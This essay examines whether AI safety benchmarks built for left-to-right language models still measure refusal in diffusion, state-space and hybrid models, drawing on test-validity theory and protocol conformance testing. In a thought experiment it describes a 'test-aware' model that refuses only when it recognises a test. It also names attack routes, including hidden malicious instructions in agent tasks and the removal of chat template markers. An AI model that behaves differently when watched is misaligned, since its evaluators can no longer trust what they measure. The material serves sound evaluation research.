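# Can behavioural safety evaluations transfer across very different AI architectures?

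## What a behavioural safety evaluation consists of, and how AI architectures differ

A behavioural safety evaluation tests an AI system solely by what the system does. An evaluator gives the system a set of inputs, records and scores the outputs, and draws a conclusion about how safe the system is. According to *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), developers cite the results in the documents that accompany new models, auditors use them when they advise on deployment, and regulators increasingly build them into frameworks such as the EU AI Act.

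Most of these tests were developed for autoregressive language models, which write an answer from left to right, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Mo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) observe in *TrustLDM* that almost all existing safety benchmarks assume this design. Some other systems fill in a whole passage over several rounds, and others keep a compressed running memory of the text. A score may not mean the same thing for these systems as for the models on which researchers validated the test. That depends on which part of the test and which feature of the system are being considered.

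### The parts of an evaluation

*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) is a typical benchmark of harmful requests. It has 440 items, or test cases, ten for each of 44 categories that range from fraud and harassment to unqualified legal advice. The group made the categories equal in size because they found that ten earlier datasets covered some topics, such as fraud, about three times as often as self-harm, which skewed averages towards the more common topics. All 440 items are phrased as commands, and a further 8,800 restate them in 20 other ways, including slang, ciphers and translation into Tamil or French.

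Before a test item reaches a model, software wraps it in the model's chat template, which uses formatting markers to show where the user's turn begins and ends. The software may also put a system prompt, a standing instruction, in front of the item. Both differ from model to model. Xie and colleagues followed each developer's documentation for the template. They gave most models no system prompt, but gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the Qwen models the line "You are a helpful assistant". These details are part of the test, along with the items. When the group deliberately left out the template markers, the share of requests that Llama-2-7b-chat fulfilled rose from 14% to 44% on the same items.

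The next component is the generation settings. A language model assigns a probability to every possible token, and software picks one. Temperature controls how far the picks stray from the most likely token, top-P restricts the choice to the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to P, and a token limit caps the answer's length. SORRY-Bench uses a temperature of 0.7, a top-P of 1.0 (no restriction) and a limit of 1,024 tokens, with one answer per item. Even some conventional models could not be run at these settings, because the interface to OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini fixed the temperature at 1.0. Other benchmarks use temperatures from almost zero up to 1, and Xie and colleagues conclude that no single value is best. They repeated the test three times on 26 models with downloadable weights and found that random variation in sampling made little difference.

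The scorer turns each answer into a verdict. In SORRY-Bench the scorer, or judge, is a small language model fine-tuned on human judgements. It counts an answer as fulfilment if it contains substantial content that directly helps with the unsafe request, even if it opens with an apology. Everything else counts as refusal, including an answer that repeats the request or makes no sense. A model too weak to write a coherent answer therefore gets the same mark as one that declines, which matters when testing unfamiliar systems. The researchers collected 7,040 human labels, trained candidate judges on 2,640 of them and tested the judges on the rest. The judge they chose reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement with people and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Khan and Hadfield-Menell group the judge model, its instructions, the rubric and the scale together, separately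 from the prompts, because a tester can change either the scoring setup or the prompts while keeping the other.

Aggregation reduces the verdicts to a number. In the notation of Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, every evaluation produces a response matrix $Y$, in which the entry $Y_{ij}$ records how system $i$ did on item $j$. If $Y_{ij}=1$ stands for fulfilment and 0 for refusal, the SORRY-Bench score of system $i$ is the average of its row:

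$$\text{fulfilment rate}_i = \frac{1}{440}\sum_{j=1}^{440} Y_{ij}$$

Some benchmarks turn the rate into a grade. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, divides a system's percentage of violating answers by that of a reference system. A ratio of 0.5 or less earns "Very Good", between 0.5 and 1.5 "Good", and 3 or more "Poor". Only the top grade, "Excellent", depends on an absolute figure, at most 0.1% violating answers. The reference uses the worse score of the two best-scoring systems among fairly open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. If a system violates the standard on 1% of items and the reference on 2%, the ratio is 0.5 and the grade is "Very Good". If newer models bring the reference down to 0.8%, the same answers earn only "Good".

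The last part of an evaluation is the claim that someone draws from the score. Xie and colleagues caution that a lower fulfilment rate does not automatically mean a safer model, since people and jurisdictions disagree about what a model should refuse. Ghosh and colleagues limit their claim to general-purpose chatbots, single exchanges and the hazards on their list, and expect that an expert attacker would obtain a much higher rate of violations. Moving from "This system complied with 30% of these requests under these settings" to "This system is disposed to refuse harmful requests" requires an inference from a test result to a construct, the property that the score is meant to measure. For the evaluation to transfer to a different kind of system, that inference must still hold there.

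### Refusal, over-refusal and harmful responses

Three easily confused rates recur in this literature. The harmful-response rate is the share of items on which the scorer judges the output harmful. The refusal rate is the share on which the system declines. In SORRY-Bench, the scorer judges only whether the system fulfilled or refused the request, so the fulfilment rate and the refusal rate add up to one. In other benchmarks, a response may be neither harmful nor a refusal, for instance when the system answers a dangerous request by offering a different kind of help. *MME-Safety* (2026) defines the harmful-response and refusal rates separately, and *UniSAFE* (2026) divides non-harmful outputs into refusals and safe answers. Both benchmarks test models that handle images as well as text.

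Over-refusal is the opposite error, in which a system refuses a harmless request. Unless an evaluation measures it, a system that refused everything would look perfectly safe. Researchers test for over-refusal with prompts that sound dangerous but are not, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) calls these prompts "lexically unsafe but semantically safe". The over-refusal rate is the share of them that the system refuses, and it depends on what counts as a refusal. In *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026), a detector compares the opening of each answer with stock refusal phrases and counts any match as a refusal, whatever text follows. *UpSafe°C* (2025) separates partial refusals from full ones because a partial refusal may still answer the harmless reading of the prompt.

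Agent evaluations score actions instead of answers. *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) puts a model in a sandboxed software project, gives it a job and logs every command, tool call and file change. Some of the 716 tasks hide a malicious instruction in a project file. Others involve no attacker, but one way of doing the job is destructive, or a note in the project warns against doing it at all. Fixed rules flag harmful commands and file changes, and a language model checks for damage that builds up over several steps that look harmless. A run counts as a violation if either method detects harm. The remaining runs are classed as safe completions, justified refusals or incapability. Refusing a job that the model could have done safely counts as incapability. Each test item is a whole episode, and the evaluation tests a model together with its scaffold, the software that passes it tool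 results and runs its commands.

### How different architectures answer the same prompt

A model's architecture is the way it computes and generates its output. In an autoregressive transformer, the most common design, the probability of a text $x$ of $L$ tokens is a product of next-token probabilities:

$$p(x) = p(x^1)\prod_{i=2}^{L} p(x^i \mid x^1,\dots,x^{i-1})$$

The model reads the prompt, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats until it produces an end marker or reaches the length limit. At each step, a mechanism called attention lets the current position draw directly on every earlier one. The software caches intermediate results for all earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, and whoever runs the model can trim or reuse the cache. The settings of SORRY-Bench apply directly to this procedure.

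A mixture-of-experts model changes another component, the processing blocks between attention layers. An ordinary transformer puts every token through the same blocks, while a mixture-of-experts model has many alternative blocks, called experts, and a small router that sends each token to a few of them. Most such models still generate text from left to right, and ordinary users see the usual controls. A tester who has the weights can also change how many experts process each token, a setting that doesn't exist in models without a router.

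State-space models do away with attention. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, set out the update that each layer of one such model, Falcon-Mamba, performs when it reads token $t$:

$$h_t = a_t\,h_{t-1} + b_t\,x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t + D x_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the layer's input, $y_t$ its output and $h_t$ the state, a memory of fixed size. The factor $a_t = e^{\Delta_t A}$ sets how much of the old state is kept, and $b_t = \Delta_t B_t$ sets how much of the new input is added. Training fixes $A$ and $D$, while the model computes $\Delta_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ afresh from each input. When the step size $\Delta_t$ is close to zero, the state barely changes; as it grows, the new token replaces more of the old state. The model can use information from the start of a long prompt only if $h$ still holds it. Recurrent models such as RWKV-6 also carry a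 state forward, with a different update rule. Both kinds of model write one token at a time, so temperature and top-P work as before. A tester can also control the state, by saving it after one text and starting the next from it.

Hybrid models combine the two mechanisms. Zamba2-7B, one of the models Bosco and Srinivasan study, uses attention in some places and a state-space scan in others, so a tester needs both the attention cache and the scan's state to reproduce the model's condition partway through a conversation.

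Masked diffusion models depart furthest from the usual procedure. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes LLaDA, a model with eight billion parameters. The answer begins as a row of masked tokens after the prompt. A network predicts all the masked tokens at once, using the text on both sides of each one. The sampler then keeps some of the predictions, masks the others again and repeats. In a step from time $t$ to an earlier time $s$, where $t=1$ means fully masked and $t=0$ means finished, it masks again a fraction $s/t$ of the tokens it has just predicted. For an answer of eight tokens in four equal steps, it keeps two tokens and masks six, then keeps two of those six and masks four, and so on until none is masked. The kept tokens stay fixed and act as "hard constraints" in later rounds (*Is Your Diffusion Sampler Actually Correct?*, 2026).

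Unlike the others, this procedure requires someone to choose the number of steps, the length of the row of masks and the rule for which predictions to keep. The rule may be random, or it may keep the predictions with the highest confidence, in which case the end of an answer can settle before its beginning. The sampler can also divide the answer into blocks and finish them from left to right. These choices affect both the quality of the text and the speed, according to *Accelerating Diffusion Large Language Models with SlowFast Sampling* (2025). A tester can also place fixed text after the masks, so that the model has to write an answer that leads up to it. Mo and colleagues vary all of these except the number of steps, testing six decoding orders, four block sizes, four answer lengths and several kinds of text around the masks.

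SORRY-Bench does not specify most of these settings, and the numbers it does give mean different things for different architectures. Its limit of 1,024 tokens is a maximum for an autoregressive model, which often stops sooner, whereas LLaDA would start with a row of 1,024 masks. Nie and colleagues report that their results hardly depend on this length, which they attribute to training on texts of varied lengths, but they tested ability, not safety.

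The five designs can overlap, because developers choose separately how information travels between positions, whether a router picks among experts, and in what order the answer appears. LLaDA is a diffusion model, but the network inside it is a transformer, and a later model, LLaDA-MoE, combines diffusion with experts. Contrasting transformers with diffusion models is therefore imprecise, because the difference is the order in which the model writes its answer.

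### Why a difference between two models is rarely about architecture alone

A finished model depends on more than its architecture. Its developer also chooses its size and training data, then uses safety training to teach it what to refuse under the developer's policies. Xie and colleagues attribute several differences between GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o to changes in OpenAI's published rules on what its models may discuss, which had become more permissive about, for example, sexual topics in medical contexts.

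LLaDA, a diffusion model, and Meta's Llama 3, an autoregressive one, both have eight billion parameters, but they differ in more than architecture. LLaDA was trained on 2.3 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. LLaDA's developers fine-tuned it on 4.5 million pairs of prompts and responses but did not use reinforcement learning, and they cite this as one reason why Llama 3's instruction-tuned version does slightly better. The two models also split text into tokens differently. If one refused more often than the other, any of these differences could be the cause. Nie and colleagues suspect that data explains much of the pattern of strengths and weaknesses they found in LLaDA's general abilities.

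Sets of models from one architectural class have the same problem. Of the four diffusion models that Mo and colleagues test, LLaDA and LLaDA-MoE were trained from scratch, LLaDA-1.5 is LLaDA after reinforcement learning, and Dream's developers converted it from an autoregressive model. Comparing LLaDA with LLaDA-1.5 can show an effect of training, because they share an architecture. If LLaDA and Dream behave differently, the cause could be their training histories or any other difference between them. Bosco and Srinivasan compare models of roughly the same size, seven or eight billion parameters, but their transformers, state-space models, recurrent model and hybrid come from several developers, each with its own training data and its own standards for what a model should refuse.

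A system named in a results table may also include more than a model. Ghosh and colleagues reached some systems through online interfaces, where a developer can add safeguards that the tester does not see. Stanford AIMS Lab points out that scores in agent tests also partly reflect the scaffold. Hu and colleagues ran the same 13 models on the same 100 tasks under three scaffolds. The average share of runs they classed as incapable was 11% under one scaffold and 21–22% under the other two.

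Isolating the effect of architecture would require two models that share their data, size, safety training and surrounding software. Nie and colleagues came close at a small scale. They trained a diffusion model and an autoregressive model, each with a billion parameters, on the same data with the same network and configuration, then compared them on six tests of ability such as general knowledge and school mathematics. Doing the same with large models would take far more computing. Training the full LLaDA took 130,000 hours of processor time on specialised chips, and the group did it only once, so their work does not show how much a second run would have differed.

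Even comparing a well-matched pair of models would not fully separate the effects of architecture from those of training. Fine-tuning an autoregressive model on an example of a refusal teaches it to predict each token from the ones before. Fine-tuning LLaDA on the same example hides a random share of the refusal and teaches the model to restore it from what remains on either side. The two models would learn different tasks from identical examples, so part of any effect of architecture on refusal may come through training. Anyone comparing the models has to state whether they count that part as an effect of architecture.

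## What it would mean for an evaluation to transfer

An evaluation transfers to a new system when its score supports a conclusion about that system as well as the same score would for the systems on which researchers validated the test. People who say that a test "works" on a new architecture may mean any of five things, each stronger than the one before:

1. The test runs on the new system and returns a score.
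2. Repeating the test there gives roughly the same score.
3. Among systems of the new kind, the test ranks those with more of the construct above those with less, as it does among the old kind.
4. Equal scores mean equal amounts of the construct, whichever kind of system earned them.
5. A threshold that justified a decision about the old systems justifies the same decision about the new ones.

### How each claim can hold while the next fails

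An evaluation can easily produce a score for a system that lacks the property it is meant to measure. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Salaudeen and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, which may return a value even though the robot has no pulse.

Even if a test runs on a model, its score may not be repeatable. SORRY-Bench leaves most of a diffusion model's settings open, so two laboratories could follow its instructions exactly, choose different values for LLaDA and report different fulfilment rates. Results can also depend on which cases a test includes. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 models, from conventional statistics to machine learning, competed to predict teenagers' school grades and other outcomes. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) report in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*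 that resampling the evaluation data changed which model predicted grades best more than half the time.

A benchmark can give repeatable scores and still rank systems in the wrong order. *Validity*, another chapter of the Stanford AIMS Lab textbook, describes an imaginary coding benchmark whose rankings barely change between runs. Its items come from a popular tutorial site, and the top models had that site in their training data. The benchmark ranks models by how much of the site they memorised, so a model that is better at programming but never saw the site ranks lower.

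An evaluation can still rank models correctly in a new setting even if its scores no longer mean the same thing. Researchers rebuilt ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, by repeating the original procedure with new images. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, existing models did 11–14% worse on the new set but kept their ranking, so the same score on the two sets meant different levels of ability. A change of architecture could have a similar effect. For example, a scorer might miss a third of the harmful answers from diffusion models, because of their odd phrasing, but none from autoregressive models. It would still rank the diffusion models correctly among themselves, but a diffusion model reported to give harmful answers 10% of the time would actually give them 15% of the time.

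Even fully comparable scores do not settle whether the same decision is right for both models. Two models might comply with dangerous requests equally rarely, while one gives far more expert help when it does. A 2% limit on compliance that was tolerable for the weaker model could be too lax for the stronger one. According to the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the EU's code for developers of general-purpose models lets a developer claim an exemption from independent external evaluation by showing that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the code. Comparable benchmark results count towards this but are not enough by themselves. Similarity in other characteristics also counts, and the article gives architecture as an example.

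### Validity: from a score to a conclusion

Psychologists and educational researchers have argued for decades about what justifies reading a test score as a measure of something else. In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variation in the results, so correlation alone is not enough. The coding benchmark is not valid by this definition because the differences between its scores are caused by memorisation rather than programming ability.

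The condition that the attribute exists can fail in practice. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a single disposition to refuse lies behind the scores of 81 AI models on HarmBench, a benchmark of 400 harmful requests. It compares statistical models with one underlying trait to a model with three related traits: one for direct requests, one for requests embedded in a longer scenario, and one for requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The three-trait model predicted results not used to fit it better than the best single-trait model (a log-loss of 0.258 against 0.322, where lower is better). The copyright items differed most from the rest, probably because reproducing a protected text depends mostly on what a model memorised in training. With those items removed, two traits still predicted slightly better than one, though the paper does not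 treat this as proof that two separate traits exist.

Two models could therefore get the same score by each failing 40 of the 400 items, even if one recited protected text and the other helped with dangerous requests. If Stewart and colleagues are right, the overall HarmBench score does not measure a single disposition to refuse even among familiar models, so that interpretation cannot transfer to very different ones. Narrower interpretations, each covering one type of item, may still hold.

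The causal definition is about variation, so it matters which systems a researcher compares. Among well-trained autoregressive chatbots, differences in the disposition to refuse may cause most of the differences in score. But a difference in score between one of those chatbots and a diffusion model could have another cause, such as fluency or sampler settings. Borsboom and colleagues advise researchers to study the processes through which the attribute affects the score. In a language model, those processes include the procedure that generates the answer, which changes with the architecture.

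Kane argues in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* that researchers validate a proposed interpretation or use of the scores, not the test itself, and that more ambitious claims need more support. The professional standards for educational and psychological testing, which Shepard (2016) quotes in *Evaluating test validity*, likewise define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of the scores for a proposed use.

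Kane's method is to write out the steps between a response and a decision, then look for evidence for each. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a practical guide to the method, lists four steps. For a refusal benchmark, scoring goes from an answer to a verdict. Generalisation goes from the verdicts on the chosen items to the system's expected refusal rate on all test items of that kind. Extrapolation goes from test items to real users' requests. Implications, the last step, goes from expected behaviour to a decision, such as whether to release the model. Kane adds that support for an interpretation of the scores does not by itself justify using them in a particular way, and that rejecting a use does not necessarily discredit the interpretation it was based on.

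Freiesleben and Zezulka treat the two accounts as complementary. Borsboom's concerns what has to be true for a test to measure something, and Kane's concerns how anyone could argue that it does. They write the structure of such an argument as

$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$$

where $M(F)$ stands for the measured scores of a set of models $F$, $A$ for the additional assumptions and $I$ for the conclusion. Running the same test on a new family $G$ supplies $M(G)$. It does not supply $A$, because the evidence for those assumptions came from $F$. Sühr and colleagues make the same point with an undergraduate mathematics exam given to eleven-year-olds. The children's marks would vary, but perhaps mainly with their skill at looking up answers on a hidden phone.

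### What validation on the first family should have involved

Anyone who wants to use a refusal test developed for autoregressive models on another architecture needs to know what its developers established for the original models. They should at least have specified what the score means, which systems it applies to, how the test is run and what decision the score is meant to inform, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends. Experts should have checked that the test items cover the kinds of request the test is meant to cover, and people should have checked the scorer's verdicts, as Xie and colleagues did for SORRY-Bench.

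The scores should also correlate with other tests of refusal, and less with tests of unrelated abilities. Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite earlier work in which many safety scores correlated strongly with general capability, so those benchmarks may not measure a separate property. If the developers make claims about real-world use, they also need evidence that the scores predict what the models do with real users.

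Unlike researchers who test people, those who test AI systems can intervene on the cause. They could fine-tune several copies of a model to refuse more or less often, while changing its other abilities as little as possible, and see whether the score changes accordingly. This comes closest to checking the causal condition directly, although the AIMS chapter warns that such clean interventions are rare.

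Many benchmarks lack such a record. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models, and *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports that slightly fewer than half came with no rationale or evidence that they measured their construct. *EvalSafetyGap* cites the same review as finding that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. If nobody validated a test on the first family, its scores support no firm conclusions even there, so the test needs to be validated on that family before anyone looks for evidence of transfer.

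### Three models that score 2%

Suppose a benchmark contains 500 harmful requests, and three models each give harmful answers to ten of them. All three have a harmful-response rate of 2%.

The refusing model understands all 500 requests and declines 490, as it would for an ordinary user. The incapable model cannot follow most of the requests. It repeats the question or produces nonsense 490 times, and a scorer that uses SORRY-Bench's rule counts all of those answers as refusals. The test-aware model understands the requests but declines 490 because it recognises from their wording that they belong to a test. It would fulfil 200 of the same 500 requests if they came up during ordinary work.

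The overall score doesn't distinguish these models, but we should predict different behaviour from each. Further training in following instructions might raise the incapable model's rate far above 2%, because only incompetence was keeping it low. Moving from the test to ordinary use would raise the test-aware model's rate to 40%. Only the refusing model's score resulted from a disposition to refuse.

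Whether the 2% is misleading depends on the conclusion someone draws from it. The refusing model and the incapable one both rarely give harmful answers as they stand, and that may be all a developer who will never update the model needs to know. But someone who concludes that the model is disposed to refuse harmful requests would be right only about the refusing model. A tester could expose the incapable model by adding harmless requests of similar length and difficulty, since it would fail those too. This would not expose the test-aware model, which would answer them.

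The thought experiment also shows how a score on an unchanged test can become weaker evidence on a new architecture. Suppose, using invented figures, that 95 of every 100 established chatbots that score 2% are refusing models, but only 50 of every 100 early models of a new design with that score are, because many of the others still struggle to follow instructions. An evaluator who reads 2% as a disposition to refuse will be wrong far more often about the new models. The items, scorer and arithmetic are the same for both groups, but rival explanations for the score are more common among the new models, and validation on the established chatbots gave evaluators little reason to look for them.

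### The assumptions behind a transfer

Suppose that a low harmful-response rate is good evidence of a disposition to refuse in autoregressive models. To conclude that the same rate is equally good evidence for a diffusion model, and for a product built around it, an evaluator has to assume five further things:

1. The items reach the new system's ways of failing. A set of typed requests cannot reveal a weakness that appears only when someone places text after a diffusion model's masks.
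2. The items function alike. Two systems with the same disposition to refuse have the same chance of passing each item, whatever their architecture. With results from enough systems, statistical tests can check this.
3. The scorer reads outputs alike. An equally harmful answer gets the same verdict whether it is polished or garbled, and a failure to answer does not pass for a refusal in one kind of system more often than in the other.
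4. Behaviour under test stands for behaviour outside it. The new system does not respond to signs of testing in a way that the old ones did not.
5. What holds for the model alone holds in the assembled system. Adding tools, memory, filters or other models does not undo what the test found.

The incapable model violates the assumption about scoring, and the test-aware model violates the assumption about behaviour outside the test. Most benchmarks do not examine the assumption about assembled systems. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reports that 68% of the safety benchmarks it surveyed use isolated, single-turn exchanges with a model, which is not how AI systems work in safety-critical settings.

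Not every conclusion needs all five assumptions. A scorer that is too lenient towards all diffusion models to the same extent can still rank them against each other, but it can't reliably compare a diffusion model with an autoregressive one. Claims about how a model behaves in use require assumption 4, and claims about a finished product also require assumption 5.

Transfer also compares how well an evaluation works on old and new systems, so an assumption can be false for both without preventing transfer. If old and new models recognise tests equally often and change their behaviour equally when they do, the score is an equally poor guide to both. If an assumption fails only for the new system, the score no longer supports the conclusion about that system, but the conclusion may still be true. For example, a diffusion model may behave well even if the test cannot measure its behaviour properly.

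### The objection that safety is not a property of a model

In *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that, with a few exceptions, a question about safety makes sense only once someone has specified the context of use. They therefore reject the idea that testing a model could establish its safety.

Their main example is the phishing email, which may mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to click a link. The text is the same as an honest email's, and the harm lies in the page behind the link, which is not part of the model's input. A model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. Disinformation raises the same problem, since a propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context later. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences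 against misuse belong outside the model, for instance in email scanners.

The argument is mainly about misuse, and it is convincing for the cases they choose. They think it applies less strongly to accidents, bias and malicious instructions hidden in a model's input. They exempt material that is objectionable regardless of how it is used, such as sexual abuse imagery of children, and they do not call the testing of models useless. The argument depends on the model not knowing its context, and agents often know more about theirs. In some SABER tasks, for instance, the agent can read a warning against the destructive action. Whether it heeds that warning depends much more on the model and its scaffold than on facts hidden from both.

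Regulators have not had to choose between the two views. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) applies to models, not whole systems, but it also calls for developers to consider the foreseeable system architecture, the other software around the model and the computing resources available when it runs in their risk assessments.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, no score can support the conclusion "this model is safe", for any architecture. A score can still support a narrower conclusion, such as "this model fulfils 2% of requests like these under these conditions", and evaluators can ask whether that figure means the same for a diffusion model. The question also arises when the context stays fixed. If a company replaces the autoregressive model in its product with a diffusion model but keeps the same users, filters and tools, it needs to know how far its earlier test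 results still apply.

Narayanan and Kapoor's own proposal depends on transfer too. They want adversarial testing to give early warning of what attackers can do with the newest models. An attack procedure developed on left-to-right models could miss what attackers can do with a diffusion model, and the warning would then come late.

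## Conformance testing: how one test suite can apply to unlike implementations

Conformance testing checks whether an implementation behaves as a written specification requires. Communications engineers routinely run the same conformance tests on products with entirely different internals. For example, they can test a laptop program that implements a protocol and a chip with that protocol built into its circuits, and a failure means the same thing for both.

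One test suite can apply to unlike products because it is based on the specification, not on any product. The tester also looks only at inputs and outputs, so the verdict does not depend on how the product generates its messages. *Conformance Testing*, a page from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, describes a dedicated test system that has full control of the product, can observe all its communications and works at open, standardised interfaces.

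*The Substitution Escrow Threshold* (Brandes, 2026) describes the current conformance programme for Kubernetes, cloud software that runs applications across many machines. Vendors run the conformance tests on their own versions and submit the results to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which reviews and certifies them. A pass is evidence that a product offers the required programming interface. It does not show that the product runs well, or that a customer could move a working system from one certified product to another without reworking identity, storage and networking. The claim about the interface can hold for every vendor's product partly because it is narrow.

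### The ISO/IEC 9646 method

Suppose a protocol has two rules. When a client sends "request", the server must reply with either "ack", meaning it accepts the job, or "busy". At all other times the server must stay silent.

Part 1 of ISO/IEC 9646 (1994) sets out the general concepts of the classic method for testing such a protocol. It covers products whose suppliers claim to implement the specifications of Open Systems Interconnection, a family of network protocols.

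Test writers go through the specification and write test purposes, which are short statements of what each test should establish. For the invented protocol, one purpose might be "a request gets a permitted reply", and another "a server that has replied 'busy' still answers the next request". The writers then expand each purpose into an abstract test case, a tree that gives the messages to send, the possible replies and the verdict at the end of each branch. The test case is abstract because it mentions no particular product.

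Each test case also specifies its points of control and observation, the places where the tester can send and observe messages. One is the network connection. Another may be inside the server, where application software exchanges data with the protocol. If a product gives no access there, the tester can use only the network connection and can check less.

Specifications usually contain options, so the laboratory has to find out what a product is meant to do. The supplier tells it by filling in a questionnaire, the protocol implementation conformance statement (PICS). In part 7 of the standard, ISO/IEC (1995) set out how to write these questionnaires, including the questions and the meaning of the expected answers. The laboratory first compares the answers with the specification. If the supplier reports that a compulsory feature is missing, the laboratory can conclude that the product does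 not conform without testing it. The laboratory also uses the answers to choose which tests to run. If "busy" were optional and a supplier declared that its server never used it, the laboratory would drop the second test purpose.

A second form, the protocol implementation extra information for testing (PIXIT), supplies the practical details. For the invented protocol, these would include the server's address, a way to make it busy, and how long to wait for a reply. A tester cannot wait indefinitely, so "silent" means that no reply came before a timer ran out. If the specification sets no deadline, a conforming server that takes four seconds to reply will fail when the tester waits only two.

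Each test ends in one of three verdicts:

- *Pass*: the product did what the test purpose required, and the tester saw no violation.
- *Fail*: the product broke a requirement.
- *Inconclusive*: the product did nothing wrong, but the test did not get far enough to check its purpose.

Suppose the laboratory wants to know whether a server recovers after replying "busy". It sends a request and the server replies "ack". That reply is allowed but shows nothing about recovery, so the verdict is inconclusive rather than pass or fail. The laboratory can then use the PIXIT to overload the server and try again. Most safety benchmarks have no inconclusive verdict. As the first section described, SORRY-Bench counts an incoherent answer as a refusal, although "inconclusive" would describe it better.

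### A formal definition of conformance

ISO/IEC 9646 organises the work of testing but explains "conforms" only in ordinary language. Computer scientists later defined it precisely. In model-based testing, which Tretmans describes in *Principles of Model Based Testing*, software generates the tests from a mathematical model of the required behaviour. One common kind of model is a labelled transition system, a set of states joined by arrows, each labelled with an input or an output.

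Tretmans defined a relation called *ioco*, for input-output conformance, between a model $i$ of the implementation and a model $s$ of the specification:

$$i \;\text{ioco}\; s \iff \forall \sigma \in \text{Straces}(s):\ \text{out}(i \text{ after } \sigma) \subseteq \text{out}(s \text{ after } \sigma)$$

Here $\sigma$ is a trace, a record of the inputs, outputs and silences so far, and $\text{Straces}(s)$ is the set of traces that the specification allows. The set $\text{out}(i \text{ after } \sigma)$ contains everything the implementation might do next without further input. Silence counts as an output and is written $\delta$. The implementation conforms if, after every allowed trace, the specification permits everything the implementation might do next.

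In the invented protocol, $\text{out}(s \text{ after request}) = \{\text{ack}, \text{busy}\}$. Three servers then compare as follows:

| Server | What it can do after a request | Within {ack, busy}? | Conforms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always replies "ack" | {ack} | Yes | Yes |
| Always replies "busy" | {busy} | Yes | Yes |
| Stays silent | {δ} | No | No |

A server that picked "ack" or "busy" at random would also conform. An implementation need not show all the permitted behaviour, as long as it shows no other behaviour. Before a request, only silence is permitted ($\text{out}(s) = \{\delta\}$), so a server that sent "ack" unprompted would fail. A server that stayed silent after a request would also fail.

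The always-busy server conforms although it never does any work, just as a language model that refuses everything looks perfectly safe. The remedy in both cases is to add requirements. For example, the protocol could also require an idle server to reply "ack", but it would then have to define "idle" by something a tester can observe or bring about.

The definition also covers only traces in the specification. The invented protocol has no rule for a client that sends a second request before it gets a reply. That trace is not in $\text{Straces}(s)$, so a server may do anything after it, including crash, and still conform.

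### Why passing the tests does not prove conformance

A test suite can be wrong in two ways. It may fail a product that conforms, or pass one that does not. A suite is sound if every conforming implementation passes it, and exhaustive if every implementation that passes it conforms:

$$\text{sound: } \; i \text{ conforms} \Rightarrow i \text{ passes} \qquad\quad \text{exhaustive: } \; i \text{ passes} \Rightarrow i \text{ conforms}$$

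A test writer can achieve soundness fairly easily by assigning "fail" only to outputs that the specification rules out at that point. For the invented protocol, a test that sends one request and fails any server that does not reply "ack" or "busy" is sound. Failing servers for replying "busy" would make it unsound, because the specification allows that reply.

Exhaustiveness is much harder to achieve. Suppose the longest test in a suite sends 1,000 requests in a row. A server that replies "ack" to the first 1,000 and then goes silent passes every test but does not conform. Lengthening the test to 1,001 requests catches that server but not one that goes silent a request later. The set of all possible tests would catch every such fault, but it is infinite. A finite suite is therefore usually sound but not exhaustive, so a failure is much stronger evidence that an implementation does not conform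 than a pass is that it does.

*Generating Complete and Finite Test Suite for ioco* (2014) shows, however, that a finite suite can be both sound and exhaustive within a predefined fault domain, meaning a stated set of implementations that might be under test, given certain assumptions about the specification and the implementation. In the invented protocol, if a server is deterministic and has at most 50 internal states, it must begin to repeat itself within 50 requests. A run of 50 requests, with a check for silence after each reply, therefore shows everything the server will ever do in response to properly spaced requests. The 50-state limit rules out the server that fails on request 1,001, because that server would need more states to count that far.

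That result depended on the assumed limit of 50, which testing alone could not have justified. An engineer might get the limit from the product's design documents or from the size of its memory.

### The test hypothesis

The definition of *ioco* compares two mathematical objects, while a tester has a real product made of code and circuits. To apply the theory, the tester has to assume that the product behaves like some model in a known class, even if nobody can write that model down. This is the test hypothesis. Slides from the NATO Summer School, Marktoberdorf (2010), express it as an equation. In slightly fuller form:

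$$\text{for some } i_{\text{IUT}} \in \text{MODS}, \quad \forall t \in \text{TESTS}:\ \text{exec}(t, \text{IUT}) = \text{obs}(t, i_{\text{IUT}})$$

IUT is the implementation under test, and MODS is the class of models. The left side is what the tester sees when running test $t$ on the real product, and the right side is what the theory predicts for the model.

The slides then use the equation to apply a proof about models to a real product. Suppose someone has proved that each model in the class passes the suite if and only if it conforms. The product passes the suite exactly when all its results earn the verdict "pass". By the hypothesis, its model has the same results, so the model passes too. By the proof, the model therefore conforms, which is what it means for the product to conform.

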